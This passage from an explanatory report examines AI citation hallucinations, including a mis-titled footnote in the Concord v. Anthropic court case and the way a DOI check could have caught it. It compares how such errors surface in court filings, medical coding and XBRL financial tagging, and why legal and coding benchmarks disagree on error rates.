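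The source existed, the link led to it, and a person had read it, so the footnote passed several of the most important checks. The link also contained the article's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each article. A program that compared the title registered under that DOI with the title in the footnote would have found the error. The same comparison catches a real reporter citation attached to the wrong case name.

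The publishers replied that the article did not support Chen's claim anyway. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) pointed out that the article recommends a margin anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, not 25 per cent as a settled standard. Dukanovic had argued that 25 per cent was consistent with that range. Both descriptions are accurate, but a number's falling within a recommended range does not show that statisticians widely accept it. The publishers had the better argument on this point, and it did not depend on the errors in the citation.

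In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the magistrate judge called the false title "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She accepted that the article was real and that a person had found it, so the lawyers had not let AI replace their judgment. But she found it hard to see how a manual check could miss a completely different title. She did not rule on whether the article supported the claim. She struck the paragraph containing the footnote, said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and ordered a sample of 5 million records.

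### Why errors in billing and company accounts are harder to see

This error became public only because the publishers' lawyers had a reason to check a footnote, the judge could demand an explanation within days, and the footnote, explanation and ruling all went into public court records.

Medical billing has fewer of these features. An insurance claim includes the codes, but the notes needed to check them are confidential. If an auditor rereads the notes and finds an error, the hospital and the insurer can correct the payment without anyone publishing the details. Insurers also have little reason to question a code that doesn't affect the payment, and most of the codes in the simulation by Chen, Hsu and Chen did not affect it.

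Company accounts are public, so anyone can compare a tag with the text. But usually no opponent gains by finding a wrong tag, and the tag doesn't appear on the printed page. When a company corrects a tag the following year, the correction looks like any other change.

It is also hard to tell whether a person or a language model made a mistake. Nothing in an XBRL fact shows whether an accountant or a model chose the concept, and the same is true of a diagnosis code on a claim. In law, though, a judge can ask a lawyer where an invented case came from, and the answer often ends up in the decision.

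XBRL International found that errors in company filings can persist in large numbers for years, and Searle and colleagues found the same in hospital codes. People made those errors before ChatGPT existed, but they suggest that a lack of complaints about AI in coding or tagging would be weak evidence of accuracy. To measure the effect of AI, an auditor would have to know which entries a model had proposed and check a random sample of entries against the underlying documents, including entries that no one had questioned.

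The 13-week trial in Taiwan that Dai and colleagues describe came closer to this, because it compared the same kind of work with and without AI suggestions. But trained coders who know researchers are measuring them may perform better than they would in a busy billing office.

### Comparison with the benchmarks

The same kind of error remains after grounding in both the commercial tools and the benchmarks. In the SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM experiments, models with access to the official list still chose many real codes that did not fit. Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI cited real decisions for rules that those decisions rejected. The commercial tools searched far larger and better-kept collections than most of the researchers had, so weak search is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

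The studies agree less about how often such errors occur. Magesh and colleagues found a hallucination in 17 to 33 per cent of legal answers, while 44 per cent of the codes submitted by Yock and colleagues' best model did not match the hospital's. These figures are not directly comparable, because one false sentence makes a whole legal answer count as wrong, while each medical code counts separately, and some of the unmatched codes were probably right.

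The court counts are harder to reconcile with the benchmarks. At GPT-5.1's error rate in the Princeton drafting experiment, 10,000 unchecked briefs would contain about 7,000 invented or misnamed citations. Courts around the world issued 376 decisions about hallucinated material in the third quarter of 2026. Most people who use AI may check the citations, or rely on it for tasks other than drafting whole briefs. Newer models may make fewer such errors than GPT-5.1, as Charlotin believes. Or courts and opponents may miss most of the errors, as journals did with invented references.

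Benchmarks score a model's answer before anyone has checked it, and the court counts cover documents that somebody checked badly or not at all. Both therefore miss the errors that careful professionals caught and those they overlooked because the source was real. In the Anthropic case, people with the right article open corrected the page numbers but did not notice that the title was wrong.
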